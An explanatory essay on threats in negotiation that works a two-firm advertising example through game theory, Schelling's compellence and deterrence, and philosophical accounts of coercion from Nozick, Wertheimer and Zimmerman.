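# Threats in negotiation: how "do this, or else" works in coercive bargaining

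## What a threat consists of

A threat in negotiation is one side's statement that it will harm the other unless the other meets its demand. Unions threaten strikes, companies threaten lawsuits and price wars, governments threaten war, and kidnappers threaten their hostages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated all of these as bargaining, in which the two parties disagree about who should get what but share an interest in avoiding the outcome that damages both. Political scientists, social psychologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have also studied threats.

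Carrying out a threat usually also hurts the side that made it. Strikers, for example, lose their wages. Much of the theory of threats therefore tries to explain why anyone should give in to a threat that its maker would rather not carry out.

### Two firms and a demand

Firms A and B sell in the same local market. A tells B to leave and threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about B's business if B stays. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat of this kind to introduce work on AI agents that bargain for their owners. The paper gives only the $100 figure, so suppose also that staying in the market is worth $300 to B, that B's exit is worth $300 to A, and that the ads would cost B $500.

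A, who makes the threat, is the *threatener*, and B, to whom A addresses it, is the *target*. The *demand* is what the target must do, or refrain from doing, to avoid the harm; here B must leave the market. The *penalty* is the harm the threatener says it will impose if the target refuses, here the ads. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the typical penalty as something the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. In these figures the ads win A no customers, and their only use to A is to make B leave.

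A game tree sets out who decides what, in which order, and what each party ends up with:

```
B decides
|
|-- B leaves ----------------------->  A:  300    B:    0
|
|-- B stays
      |
      A decides
      |
      |-- A runs no ads ------------>  A:    0    B:  300
      |
      |-- A runs the ads ----------->  A: -100    B: -200
```

The numbers at the ends of the branches are *payoffs*. A payoff measures how much an outcome is worth to a party, counting everything that party cares about. For instance, B's −200 in the bottom line is the 300 from staying minus the 500 in damage from the ads. The tree leaves out a fourth possibility, that B leaves and A runs the ads anyway, because A would spend $100 for nothing.

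A's announcement does not appear in the game tree. The branches and payoffs are the same as if A had said nothing.

### Why B can ignore the threat

*Backward induction* is the standard way to solve a tree like this one. One starts at the last decision, works out what the party there would choose, and then steps back to the decision before it, assuming that the earlier party has worked out the same thing.

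A decides last, after B has already refused. Running the ads would leave A with −100 and doing nothing would leave it with 0, so A does nothing. Only the prospect of the ads could have helped A, and only while B was still deciding. But B can foresee A's choice, so it is choosing between leaving for 0 and staying for 300. It stays, and the game ends at (0, 300), as it would have without the threat.

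If B believed A, it would leave, because leaving gives it 0 and staying and facing the ads gives it −200. The penalty is therefore large enough to move B. The threat fails only because A, at its last choice, would get −100 from running the ads and 0 from not running them.

The same result follows from looking at the tree's equilibria. An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each party, such that neither party could do better by changing its own plan while the other keeps to its own. This tree has two if each party settles on a definite plan. In one, B stays and A plans to run no ads. In the other, B leaves and A plans to run the ads if B stays. The second is an equilibrium because B would get −200 by staying, while A already gets 300 and never has to carry out its plan. Backward induction adds a stricter requirement, that each plan also make sense at decisions the parties never reach.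 A's plan to run the ads fails this requirement. Game theorists call an equilibrium that meets the requirement *subgame perfect*, and only the equilibrium in which B stays qualifies.

Schelling put this difficulty at the centre of his account. He was interested in threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it. His examples include a driver who threatens to ram a car that does not yield, a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour, and a person who threatens to blow up everyone in the room unless somebody closes the window. In each case the listener can reason as B does. He argued that such a threat must involve some notion of commitment, real or fake, to work by more than suggestion. A commitment is a step that binds a party to a later action or penalises it for backing out. If A could arrange to lose more than $100 by backing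 down, A would choose to carry out the threat, and B would therefore comply.

The outcome changes when that last comparison goes the other way. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) offers a deliberately simplified model of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States blockades Cuba, and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. If it does, the United States must choose between fighting, which gives it −10, and giving way, which gives it −15. Giving way is worse, so the United States would fight. The Soviet Union therefore compares −10 for a war with −2 for staying clear of the blockade, and stays clear. The same method led B to ignore A, but here the prospect of a penalty deters because the party with the last move would prefer to carry it out.

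The argument against A's threat also assumes that B knows A's payoffs, that A chooses by calculation and not out of anger, and that nothing outside the game tree matters, such as a third firm watching to see whether A keeps its word. Real bargaining may not meet these assumptions. Schelling acknowledged that the results of assuming rational behaviour might prove "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature". I read backward induction here as a statement of the problem a threatener has to solve, and a rather weak prediction of what any particular target will do.

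### Threats cost when they fail, promises when they work

If B believes A and leaves, A collects 300 and never buys an ad. A only had to make the threat and do whatever it took to convince B.

Suppose B refuses and A runs the ads. A ends with −100 and B with −200. Both would have done better if A had said nothing, which would have left A with 0 and B with 300. Schelling noticed the interval after the refusal and before the ads, when neither firm wants them to run. The threat no longer serves a purpose, and A's only remaining reason to run the ads is its commitment, if it made one. Both firms would like to undo that commitment but may have no way to.

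Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent acts in accordance with them. A threat is costly to its maker when it fails, while a promise is costly when it succeeds. Suppose A tries to buy B out instead of threatening it. Staying is worth 300 to B, so B will want at least 300 to leave. B's exit is also worth only 300 to A, so A would gain nothing by paying that much and would lose by paying more. A threat, if it works, gets A the same exit for free. This is a large part of why threats are attractive, and it doesn't depend on A being especially nasty.

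Promises have a credibility problem too, but the maker is tempted to go back on a promise after the target complies, rather than after the target refuses, as with a threat. Once B has left, A would rather keep the money, so by backward induction B should not leave on the strength of A's word. Schelling pointed out that this is why the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the legal privileges of corporations, is worth having. A firm that nobody can sue cannot make a promise that anybody should rely on.

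How large a promise or a threat should be also depends on when A has to pay for it, which is when a promise works but when a threat fails. If A offers $400 where $300 would have been enough, it wastes $100. If A threatens a $1,000 campaign where a $100 one would have been enough, and B leaves, the excess costs A nothing. Schelling compares this to threatening prison for overtime parking. The penalty is harsher than necessary, but it costs little if it keeps everyone from overparking, provided that drivers don't find it too awful to believe.

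He added several qualifications. A threatener may have to buy the means of punishment and display them, and bigger means may cost more. A threat can also be carried out by accident, as when a gun fires before the victim has had time to comply, or a watchdog bites someone who was not trespassing. Most importantly, a threat may fail for reasons the threatener did not foresee. The target may have misheard the threat, or may value what it is defending more than the threatener supposed.

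The example can show how that last risk works. Say that A has bound itself to run the ads if B stays, and that there is a probability *r* that B stays anyway. On average A can then expect

300 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r* = 300 − 400*r*.

Without a threat A gets 0, so the threat is worth making as long as *r* is below three in four. With a $1,000 campaign, A's expected payoff is 300 − 1,300*r*, so the threat is worth making only if *r* is below about 23 per cent. Making a threat larger than necessary adds no expected loss only if A is sure it will succeed. If the larger campaign frightened B more, *r* would fall, which might offset the larger loss from a failed threat. But a bigger penalty won't help if the risk comes from a garbled message.

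### Defining the term

Schelling's definition follows from the difficulty about A's last move. In his sense, a threatener asserts that they will do something if the other party behaves in a certain way, though they would plainly prefer not to do it if that happened. In a footnote he shortens this to "a credible declaration of a conditional choice for second move". The threatener moves second because the target first complies or refuses.

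This captures what is puzzling about threats but not what makes them unpleasant. The longer wording mentions no harm and no demand. Taken alone, it would also fit A's promise to pay B for leaving, since A would prefer to keep the money once B had left. (Schelling distinguishes threats from promises in other ways.) The wording also excludes any penalty that the speaker would be content to carry out, though people would often call that a threat too.

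In negotiation research, the psychologist Dean Pruitt (1981), in *Negotiation Behavior*, defined a threat as "a communication of intent to punish the other if the other fails to concede". The negotiation consultant Matthias Schranner (2024), in *Stage 7*, quotes the sentence in his notes for further reading on threats. The definition includes the harm, the demand and the need to tell the target about them. It leaves out Schelling's problem, because it doesn't consider how much carrying out the punishment would hurt the threatener or explain why the target should believe in the intent. The word "concede" also fits a demand to hand something over better than a demand to leave something alone, although people threaten for both purposes.

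A definition that joins the two would be "a declared conditional commitment to harm someone unless they meet a demand." A declared commitment can be a bluff. If A says it will buy ads but doesn't intend to, it has still made a threat, and the threat may work.

A conditional threat covers what A will do if B complies as well as what A will do if B refuses. The difference between the two puts pressure on B. If B expected A to run the ads either way, and expected them to hurt as much outside the market as in it, leaving would not reduce the harm and B might as well stay. Schelling made this point about nuclear deterrence, where a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise of no destruction in return for compliance.

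The word "threat" has another common meaning, which causes some confusion in the literature. In a review titled *Social Psychological Threat Research*, Ramsey (1974) found a wide variety of definitions and sorted them roughly into two groups. Some writers meant a deliberate technique for influencing another party, while others meant the anticipation of impending danger. In the second sense, an army massing near a border or a new competitor with lower costs is a threat even though nobody has demanded anything. From here on, the word means the conditional commitment. If A were planning its ad campaign regardless of what B did, B would be in danger of losing $500, but A would not be threatening B.

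## The two forms: forcing an action and preventing one

Firm A demanded that B leave a market where B was already selling. If B had only been planning to open there, A could have made much the same threat to keep it out. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), separates these two uses of a threat. A *compellent threat* ("do *a*, or else I do *b*") aims to make the target do something it is not doing, or undo something it has done. A *deterrent threat* ("do not do *a*, or else I do *b*") aims to keep the target from doing something it has not done. "Deterrence" was already in common use. Schelling coined "compellence" because "coercion" covers both forms and "compulsive" had come to mean something else.

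### The same payoffs in both forms

Suppose B has not yet entered the market. A tells it to stay out and threatens the same $100 campaign if it opens. The other figures stay the same.

```
B decides
|
|-- B stays out -------------------->  A:  300    B:    0
|
|-- B enters
      |
      A decides
      |
      |-- A runs no ads ------------>  A:    0    B:  300
      |
      |-- A runs the ads ----------->  A: -100    B: -200
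```

This tree differs from the earlier one only in the labels on B's branches, so backward induction gives the same result, and B ignores the threat and enters. If B thinks that A will run the ads with probability *p*, defying A is worth 300 − 500*p* on average and complying is worth 0. B should therefore comply when *p* is above 60 per cent, whether complying means leaving or staying out.

A sceptic could conclude that there is only one form, because one can restate any demand to do something as a demand not to fail to do it. "Leave the market" becomes "do not remain in the market", and "do not enter" becomes "stay out". If the payoffs also match, the two forms seem to differ only in wording.

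The same demand can be worded with or without "not", so the wording doesn't determine whether a threat is meant to force an action or prevent one. The test is whether the target would comply by carrying on as it is. If B is outside a market and is told to stay out, it complies by changing nothing. If B is already in the market and is told to leave, changing nothing is a refusal, even if the demand is worded as "do not remain".

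Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, used a similar test to compile a dataset of 210 compellent threats between states. He includes a threat only if it demands a material change in the status quo, so that the target cannot comply by doing nothing. This rule excludes China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea, because US troops had not yet crossed, even though Washington had approved the crossing. By the same reasoning, A's threat would still be deterrent if B had signed a lease but not yet opened.

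### What the game tree leaves out

The game tree does not show how long anything takes, but much of the practical difference between the two forms has to do with time. If B is outside the market, the penalty is due when B enters, and A can happily wait for years until then. If B is already inside, it can refuse simply by staying open, so A has to set a date after which staying counts as refusal. Otherwise, as Schelling put it, "tomorrow never comes". The deadline must also suit the demand. B cannot comply within a week if it needs a month to close down, and it has no reason to start if A allows ten years.

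Sechser disagrees with Schelling about how strict the deadline requirement is. He reports that compellent threats between states rarely include an explicit deadline, though they sometimes imply one, because leaders like to keep their options open. He therefore leaves deadlines out of his definition and treats their usefulness as an empirical question. Schelling's reasoning shows that the target needs some idea of when the penalty will come, but not that the threatener has to announce a date.

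A threatener who wants to force an action may also have to move first. Schelling illustrated this with two cars. You can keep another driver from going down a street by parking across it, and the other driver then decides whether to collide with you. To make you move, the other driver has to come at you too fast to stop, while leaving you enough time to get out of the way. Often the only way to commit to an action is to start it. A compellent threatener may therefore have to begin the penalty and keep it up until the target gives in, while a deterrent threatener only has to be ready to impose it if the target acts.

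A threat that works costs the threatener nothing if the penalty stays in reserve, but it does cost something if the penalty has already begun. Suppose A spreads its campaign over ten weeks, spending $10 and doing B $50 of damage each week. If B leaves after three weeks, A has got its way but has spent $30. The pressure on B also declines as the campaign goes on, because less damage remains to be avoided. At the start, B can avoid $500 of damage by leaving, which is more than the $300 that staying is worth. By the end of week four, it can avoid only $300, and after that it does better to stay, provided that staying is still worth $300. Schelling's extreme case is a person who holds a large bomb and threatens to throw it unless somebody moves. Nobody believes the threat until the bomb is in the air, when moving can no longer prevent the damage.

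Compliance is also easier for onlookers to recognize when a threat forces an action than when it prevents one. If B never opens a shop, it can say that it never wanted to, but if it closes a working shop a week after an ultimatum, people will conclude that it gave in. Schelling observed that the Soviet Union could not claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. By contrast, it never had to concede that NATO had kept it out of Western Europe, and nobody can be sure that NATO did.

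### Stopping something already under way

Suppose A has come to accept B's presence, but B has begun selling at half price and A demands that B stop. The demand is compellent by the test above, because the discount continues if B changes nothing, even though asking B to do less sounds like prevention. A again has to choose a date and perhaps make the first move. Schelling took this view of demands to end overflights, blockades and occupations. He thought deterring the *continuance* of something has some of the character of a compellent threat, especially in its timing.

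A demand to stop an ongoing activity can still be as clear as a deterrent one. If a state demands an end to spy flights over its territory or fishing within its twelve-mile limit, there is little doubt about how much has to stop. A demand to end support for insurgents is much less clear, because such support has many parts and is hard to observe.

A threat meant to stop an ongoing activity works almost like a deterrent threat if the activity consists of separate acts. Each spy flight needs a new decision, so the threat can apply to the next flight, with its take-off as the deadline. An occupation can continue without a new decision, so it has no such deadline. A threatener can sometimes use a date when the other side must act to continue. If B's lease runs out in January, A can tell B not to renew it. A still wants B gone, but B can now comply by doing nothing while A waits.

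The Cuban missile crisis involved both forms. In Slantchev's model of the crisis, the Soviet Union decides whether to run the American blockade, so the threat is deterrent. The United States had also warned against installing missiles in Cuba, and when that warning failed, it had to get them removed. Schelling liked the blockade because it recovered some advantages of deterrence. Once the navy was in position it could wait, and the Soviet ships still had time to turn round. But the blockade could not remove the missiles already on the island, and the demand to withdraw them was compellent.

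The distinction between forcing an action and preventing one assumes that the parties agree on what the status quo is. Sechser recounts a dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington saw the threats as protecting Taiwan, but the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that Beijing saw them as compellent, meant to make China accept an unnatural division of the country. Sechser classifies such cases only by who physically held what when the threat was made. This makes his classifications consistent, but a target that believes it is being robbed will not accept them.

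### Why forcing might be harder than preventing

Many scholars think that compellent threats are harder to carry off than deterrent ones. Besides the burden of moving first, they offer several reasons, which fit together into an argument:

1. Giving in to a compellent threat is a visible act of submission, so the target loses face.
2. The target also gives up something it already has, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.
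3. The target often cannot tell how much it has to do, or whether the threatener will then ask for more.
4. Giving in to a deterrent threat has these drawbacks to a smaller degree or not at all.
5. So a compellent threat is more likely to fail than a deterrent threat with the same stakes and the same penalty.

A moderate amount of pride can defeat A's threat. Even if B is certain that the ads will follow, leaving is only $200 better than staying, so B will stay and take the damage if being seen to give in would cost it more than that. Schelling worried about this effect in the bombing of North Vietnam, which could increase the government's desire to comply while making compliance more humiliating. He suggested that a threatener might sometimes do better to communicate its demands privately or leave them somewhat vague.

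But a demand kept vague to reduce the target's humiliation can leave the target less sure where it can stop. Schelling remarked that "stop where you are" is simple, while "go back" raises the question of how far. If A tells B to leave "the local market", B may wonder whether it can still deliver from the next town, and whether A will object to that next. Sechser cites a related argument by Posen (1996) that yielding to a compellent threat invites future predation, while yielding to a deterrent threat does not. B would add any further losses it expects to the cost of losing face, and the total only has to exceed $200.

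The premise about losses comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and losses normally count for more than gains (Zamir 2012). B loses 300 that it already has if it leaves the market, but only forgoes 300 that it might have had if it stays out.

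Suppose B counts every dollar lost as two. If it is outside the market, it weighs a possible gain of 300 against a possible loss of 200 that feels like 400. It will stay out if it puts the chance of the ads above about 43 per cent, instead of the earlier 60. If B is inside, leaving is a loss of 300 and suffering the ads is a loss of 500. The doubling applies to both, so the threshold remains 60 per cent. In this example, loss aversion makes deterrence easier without making compellence harder. Another part of Kahneman and Tversky's theory can explain why compellence would be harder. People facing a certain loss will often gamble to avoid it, so B might risk the ads even when leaving would be better on average.

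Experiments described in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) fit this account fairly well. Deterrence took less effort than expected and compellence took more. As the stakes and the threatened costs grew, the relative effort needed fell substantially for deterrence but only slightly for compellence.

Loss aversion is disputed. In the blog post *The case against loss aversion*, Collins discusses a critique by David Gal and Derek Rucker and concludes that loss aversion is not a general principle and appears mainly under certain conditions, including when the stakes are material. Serious threats usually meet that condition. Inertia could also explain part of the asymmetry, because a target that does nothing complies with a deterrent threat but refuses a compellent one.

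### Successes that nobody can count

The argument is hard to check by comparing how often each kind of threat succeeds, because successful deterrence leaves no event to count. When a compellent threat works, somebody withdraws, pays or dismantles something. If no attack follows a deterrent threat, the threat may have worked, but HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023) notes that the adversary may also never have meant to attack, have lacked the means, or have held back for some unrelated reason.

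Suppose 100 firms could enter firm A's market, and all know that A attacks newcomers with ads. Ninety never try. Ten announce plans to enter, A threatens each of them, and two withdraw. On the visible record, A deterred two firms out of ten. If all ninety quiet firms stayed away for fear of the ads, A deterred 92 out of 100. If eighty of the ninety had no interest in the market and the other ten stayed away out of fear, A deterred 12 of the 20 interested firms. The same record is consistent with success rates of 20, 60 and 92 per cent.

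The ten firms that came forward are also unusual. They knew about the ads and came anyway, so the market was probably worth a great deal to them. Fearon (2002) makes this point about states in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*. He distinguishes general deterrence, which prevents a challenge from arising, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a challenger that has already made its first move. A state that challenges a defender it expects to fight back must want the prize badly. In such a crisis, the defender's threat is relatively credible but also relatively likely to fail.

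Fearon used this to explain why two pairs of researchers had reached very different conclusions about threats made in crises to protect a third country. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 cases. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of the cases as genuine deterrence encounters, and found successful threats in at most two. They excluded many cases because the challenger or the defender did not seem serious. Fearon argued that this left them with the crises in which deterrence was most likely to fail.

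Compellent threats have a selection problem too, since threateners choose whom to threaten and what to demand. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, criticise most studies of nuclear compellence for not dealing with this problem adequately. But fewer compellent successes than deterrent ones are likely to go unrecorded. Sechser points out that some of the most important deterrent threats work without anyone stating them, whereas a demand for a specific action is harder to imply.

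Counting only crises therefore makes deterrence look less effective than it is, while counting every quiet border as a success makes it look more effective. Even if we had a reliable success rate for compellent threats between states, we would have no reliable deterrent rate to compare it with. The argument that forcing is harder may still be right, but we can't prove it by comparing success rates, which might have seemed the easiest way. Experiments are better suited to the comparison because researchers can set up similar situations of both kinds. The 2004 results favour the argument, though researchers cannot reproduce in a laboratory what a government or a firm stands to lose.

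### Why "or else" introduces a threat

"Mow the lawn or I will fine you" sounds natural, but "Mow the lawn or I will pay you" sounds odd, partly because the speaker asks for mowing and offers to pay for not mowing. A listener trying to make sense of the second sentence may wonder whether the money is somehow undesirable.

"Don't mow the lawn or I will pay you" fixes that, because the money now goes to somebody who mows. In elementary logic, "X or Y" is equivalent to "if not X, then Y", so this sentence has the same content as "If you mow the lawn, I will pay you". Yet it still sounds wrong with "or", even though the "if" version is a good promise.

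| Sentence | What triggers the consequence | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| If you don't mow the lawn, I will fine you | Not mowing | A threat |
| Mow the lawn or I will fine you | Not mowing | A threat |
| If you mow the lawn, I will pay you | Mowing | A promise |
| Don't mow the lawn or I will pay you | Mowing | Odd, or a threat to inflict money on someone |

Van Rooij and Franke (2012) try to solve this puzzle in *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions*. They assume that mentioning an action makes it more salient, and so makes the listener slightly more likely to do it. A speaker who wants a mown lawn should therefore mention mowing. "Mow the lawn or I will fine you" and "If you mow the lawn, I will pay you" both do this. The other two sentences mention leaving the grass alone.

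With "If you don't mow the lawn, I will fine you", the speaker can make up for the sentence's weakness by threatening a bigger fine, which costs nothing if the listener mows. With "Don't mow the lawn or I will pay you", the speaker would have to offer more money, and pay it whenever the offer worked. This is the same asymmetry that Schelling described between threats and promises. Of the four sentences, only the "or" promise has a weakness that is expensive to fix. Van Rooij and Franke suggest that languages have evolved not to use "or" for promises because it is ineffective, rather than that people work this out each time they speak.

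The explanation is clever, but Van Rooij and Franke argue for the effect of mentioning an action without testing it on these sentences, and a slight disadvantage seems too small to explain why they sound so wrong. A simpler account might be enough for the lawn sentences. A speaker who gives an order shows what they want, and "or" introduces what will happen if they don't get it, presumably something unpleasant. This account less clearly covers Van Rooij and Franke's main examples, which are statements about what the listener "will" do rather than imperatives, although people can use such statements to give orders.

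"Or" distinguishes threats from promises, but it appears in both forms of threat. A can say "leave, or I will run the ads" to force an action, or "stay out, or I will run the ads" to prevent one. "And" can be used in both promises and threats. "Mow the lawn and I will pay you" is a promise, while Schelling's "One more step and I shoot" is a deterrent threat. The listener tells them apart by whether the consequence is welcome.

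Taken literally, "If you stay, I will run the ads" leaves open what A will do if B leaves. But listeners tend to hear "if" as "if and only if", which linguists call *conditional perfection*. Van Rooij and Franke trace this to the purpose of the sentence. The threat gives B a reason to leave only if leaving prevents the ads, so B assumes that a sensible speaker also means that leaving will prevent them. A therefore benefits from a promise it never made, and could still run the ads after B leaves without contradicting itself.

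## Telling threats from warnings, offers and walking away

If firm A tells firm B "If you stay, I will run the ads," the statement is a warning rather than a threat when A has its own reasons to advertise against a rival. A small change to the sentence turns it into a promise or an offer. People often blur these distinctions on purpose. A buyer who says "match this price or I buy elsewhere" may be reporting a plan or applying pressure.

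### One sentence pattern, several uses

| What A tells B | The facts behind it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| If you stay, I will run the ads. | The ads win A no customers. | A threat |
| If you stay, I will run the ads. | The ads earn A more than they cost. | A warning |
| If you stay, the new ring road will take your customers. | A has no say over the road. | A warning |
| If you leave, I will pay you. | A owes B nothing. | A promise and an offer |

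A warning tells the listener about a harm that the speaker is not using to get its way. The harm may be outside the speaker's control, or it may be something the speaker would do for its own reasons.

Suppose the ads would bring A $150 of new business as long as B is open. Running them would leave A $50 better off, so B leaves because it can expect A to run them if it stays. The warning works where the threat failed, although the words and the damage to B are the same. A threatener therefore has good reason to pass off its threats as warnings, for instance by claiming that the ads were already in next year's budget.

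Warnings can also be lies. A might invent the ring road or bluff about the ads, and either lie could drive B out at a cost of 300. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff is still likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning, and wrongful in a different way. One difference here is that only the bluff presents A as somebody who will hurt B for disobeying.

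A conditional statement is a threat in the sense that matters for bargaining only if it gives the listener a reason to do one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* give the example "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you", which is conditional and alarming but gives the listener no such reason.

Promises and offers often come in the same sentence, as in the last row of the table. A promise binds the speaker to do something. An offer gives the listener an extra option, which the listener can turn down and be no worse off than before, so identifying an offer requires knowing how the listener stood before the speaker made it. If A puts cash on the table in exchange for B's keys, it makes an offer but no promise. A can also make a promise without offering B a deal, for example by vowing to sponsor the town's football team.

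### Worse off than what?

The philosopher Robert Nozick made this comparison central to the subject in his essay *Coercion* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion (2023) credits the essay with influencing almost all later work on coercion in analytic philosophy. In somewhat simplified form, Nozick's analysis is that A coerces B if A credibly tells B that A will make some action less attractive than not taking it, A does this to keep B from taking the action, and B holds back partly for that reason. If B acts anyway, A has threatened B but has not coerced B.

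The encyclopedia's article distinguishes threats from offers by comparing whichever of the speaker's two proposed outcomes the listener likes less with a *baseline*, the situation used to judge whether a proposal would make the listener worse or better off. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline and an offer if it is not. For example, a robber proposes to hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so this is a threat. A travel agent proposes to withhold a holiday unless the customer pays. Going without a free holiday is normal, so this is an offer.

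The method also works for mixed proposals, which philosophers call "throffers". Suppose A will pay B $50 to leave but will run the ads if B stays. B would rather leave with the $50 than stay and face the ads, and the ads are worse for B than the baseline, so the whole proposal is a threat.

The hard part is choosing the baseline, meaning what the listener expected beforehand. In Stuart Armstrong's *semi open thread blackmail*, an online discussion that collected borderline cases, one participant described a couple dividing the chores. "If you do the dishes, I will do the laundry" is a fair swap when nobody knows whose turn it is. "Unless you do the dishes, I won't do the laundry" is pressure when the laundry is already the speaker's job by custom. Both sentences link the same two chores, but in the second case the listener already expected the speaker to do the laundry.

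Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of those adjectives can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and in his best-known example the two differ. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes one day to skip the beating if, and only if, the slave performs some task. The slave would ordinarily get a beating, so refusing leaves him no worse off than usual, and the proposal looks like an offer. But nobody ought to beat him at all, and compared with a day without a beating, refusing makes him worse off, so the proposal is a threat. Calling it a threat fits the natural judgement that a slave who does the task to escape the beating is coerced.

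In another of Nozick's examples, the two baselines differ in the opposite direction. A drug dealer tells an addicted regular customer that he will stop selling to him unless the customer assaults somebody. Losing the drugs would leave the customer worse off than usual, but nobody owes him drugs.

When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used whichever one the target prefers. The slave would rather treat a day without a beating as normal, and the addict would presumably rather treat getting his supply as normal, so both receive threats. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the target's preferences should matter only when the baselines conflict, and proposed following them in every case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a utility that cuts off people who don't pay their bills seems to be coercing them.

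Comparing a proposal with what usually happens is an unreliable way to tell a threat from an offer, even in ordinary trade. The teaching notes *Coercion* (2026) summarise the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than they were, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

A more serious problem for bargaining is that A could turn any threat into an offer by starting the penalty first, which compellent threateners often have to do anyway. Suppose A has run the ads for two months before making a demand. B can then expect a third month, so "If you leave, I will stop the ads" becomes an offer.

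David Zimmerman's *Coercive wage offers* (1981) proposes a baseline that avoids this. The paper is concerned with workers who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation. The encyclopedia illustrates his view with an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island. If the employer has also prevented anyone from building boats, the proposal should be compared with the islander's position without that interference. The same comparison removes A's earlier ads and the slave owner's earlier beatings from the baseline, so both proposals are threats. This approach doesn't require a full theory of what people owe each other, though one still has to decide what counts as interference. Critics can also reply that the employer coerces the islander by blocking the boats, and that the job is still just an offer.

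### What the target has a right to

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moralised baseline. A proposal is a threat if the speaker indicates that refusal will leave the target worse off than the target ought to be. Usually this means the speaker proposes to violate the target's rights. For the threat to coerce, the target must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but if the demand were to commit murder, refusing might still be reasonable.

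On this account, A threatens B if the ads are lies about B's kitchen, but not if they are true and A has every right to publish them, even though the ads would do $500 of damage and their only purpose is to drive B out.

The usual charge against Wertheimer's approach is that it is circular:

1. People object to a proposal on the ground that it is a threat.
2. The proposal is a threat only if the penalty would leave the target worse off than it ought to be.
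3. So one has to know that the penalty is wrong before one can call the proposal a threat.

This reasoning is not circular when the ads are lies, because B has a right not to be lied about whether or not A demands anything. We can therefore establish that the ads are wrong first, and then conclude that A is threatening B. The reasoning becomes circular if the ads are true and the only thing wrong with them is that A is using them as a threat, because Wertheimer's account then has no independent wrong to start from.

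Even if it isn't circular, a moralised definition can make the concept of coercion explain less. Zimmerman started from the intuition that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. If an act counts as coercive only once it has been shown to violate a right, the loss of freedom no longer explains the wrong. In the wage case, Nozick denied that employers coerce workers who must take the job or starve, because the employers act within their rights. Anyone who wants to say the workers are unfree must then first argue about property. Zimmerman (2002), in *Taking liberties*, goes further and calls it dangerous to build prior rights and wrongs into the concepts of freedom and coercion. Defenders of a moral baseline may also disagree about its content. A footnote in *Coercive Wage Offers* mentions some who would include overall welfare as well as rights.

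The moralised account also has an awkward implication for criminal law. If the state may rightly imprison thieves, the threat of prison is not a threat to make them worse off than they ought to be. The legal philosopher William Edmundson concluded that just law enforcement is not coercive. Others, including Wertheimer, allow that coercion can be justified when other considerations outweigh what is wrong with it.

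When studying bargaining, it is simpler to decide whether something is a threat before asking whether it is wrong. White (2015), in *On the moral objection to coercion*, allows for this by reserving "coercive threat" for the objectionable cases and asking what distinguishes them from permissible threats. A police officer and a gangster can both say "do this, or else", and the target of either has to work out whether the speaker means it. Wertheimer himself accepted that different baselines suit different questions, so we can use a moralised baseline to judge blame and another to predict what people will do.

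### Would the threatener do it anyway?

Decision theorists who discuss extortion often classify a proposal as a threat when the speaker would not want to do *b*, the harmful act, if the demand had no chance of being met. In that case, *b* is there only to put pressure on the target. This test needs no theory of rights. A target that wants to refuse all threats while still accepting good deals needs a test of this kind.

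In Armstrong's example, one person agrees to build a car for another for £100, and the contract doesn't specify the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. The buyer much prefers black, and assumes nobody would use £150 of paint on a £100 car. The builder then commits himself to painting it green unless the buyer pays another £10.

One participant in the discussion called this blackmail because the builder "would have no motive to paint the car green if B were a rock". A rock can't be frightened into paying, so the builder would gain nothing by spending the extra £149. The same reasoning applies whenever green paint costs more than black. If green were cheaper, the builder would have his own reason to use it, and £10 for black could be an ordinary charge for an extra.

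The same test shows why refusing to give something away isn't usually a threat. Someone who won't sell a chicken for less than $5 normally wants to keep the chicken or get paid for it. Another participant argued that refusing would be blackmail only if the owner would rather give the chicken away than keep it, and was withholding it just to get the $5.

A's original ads are a threat because A would not run them against a rock, but the ads that bring in $150 are a warning because A would run them anyway. If A offers to cancel these profitable ads for a fee, both sides gain from any fee between the $50 profit A would lose and the $500 of damage B would avoid. By this test the fee is a trade, though B may well think of it as protection money.

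The test fails when A's reputation makes the ads worth running. Suppose a third firm is considering entering the market but would stay out if it saw A punish B, and keeping it out would be worth another $300 to A. If B refuses to leave, the ads now bring A a net $200, so A wants to run them even if it is certain that B will never leave. The test therefore classifies the ads as a warning. Yet A is still hurting B to enforce a demand, and the ads are profitable only because the third firm will stay out for fear of them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists such signals to third parties among the factors that complicate real cases.

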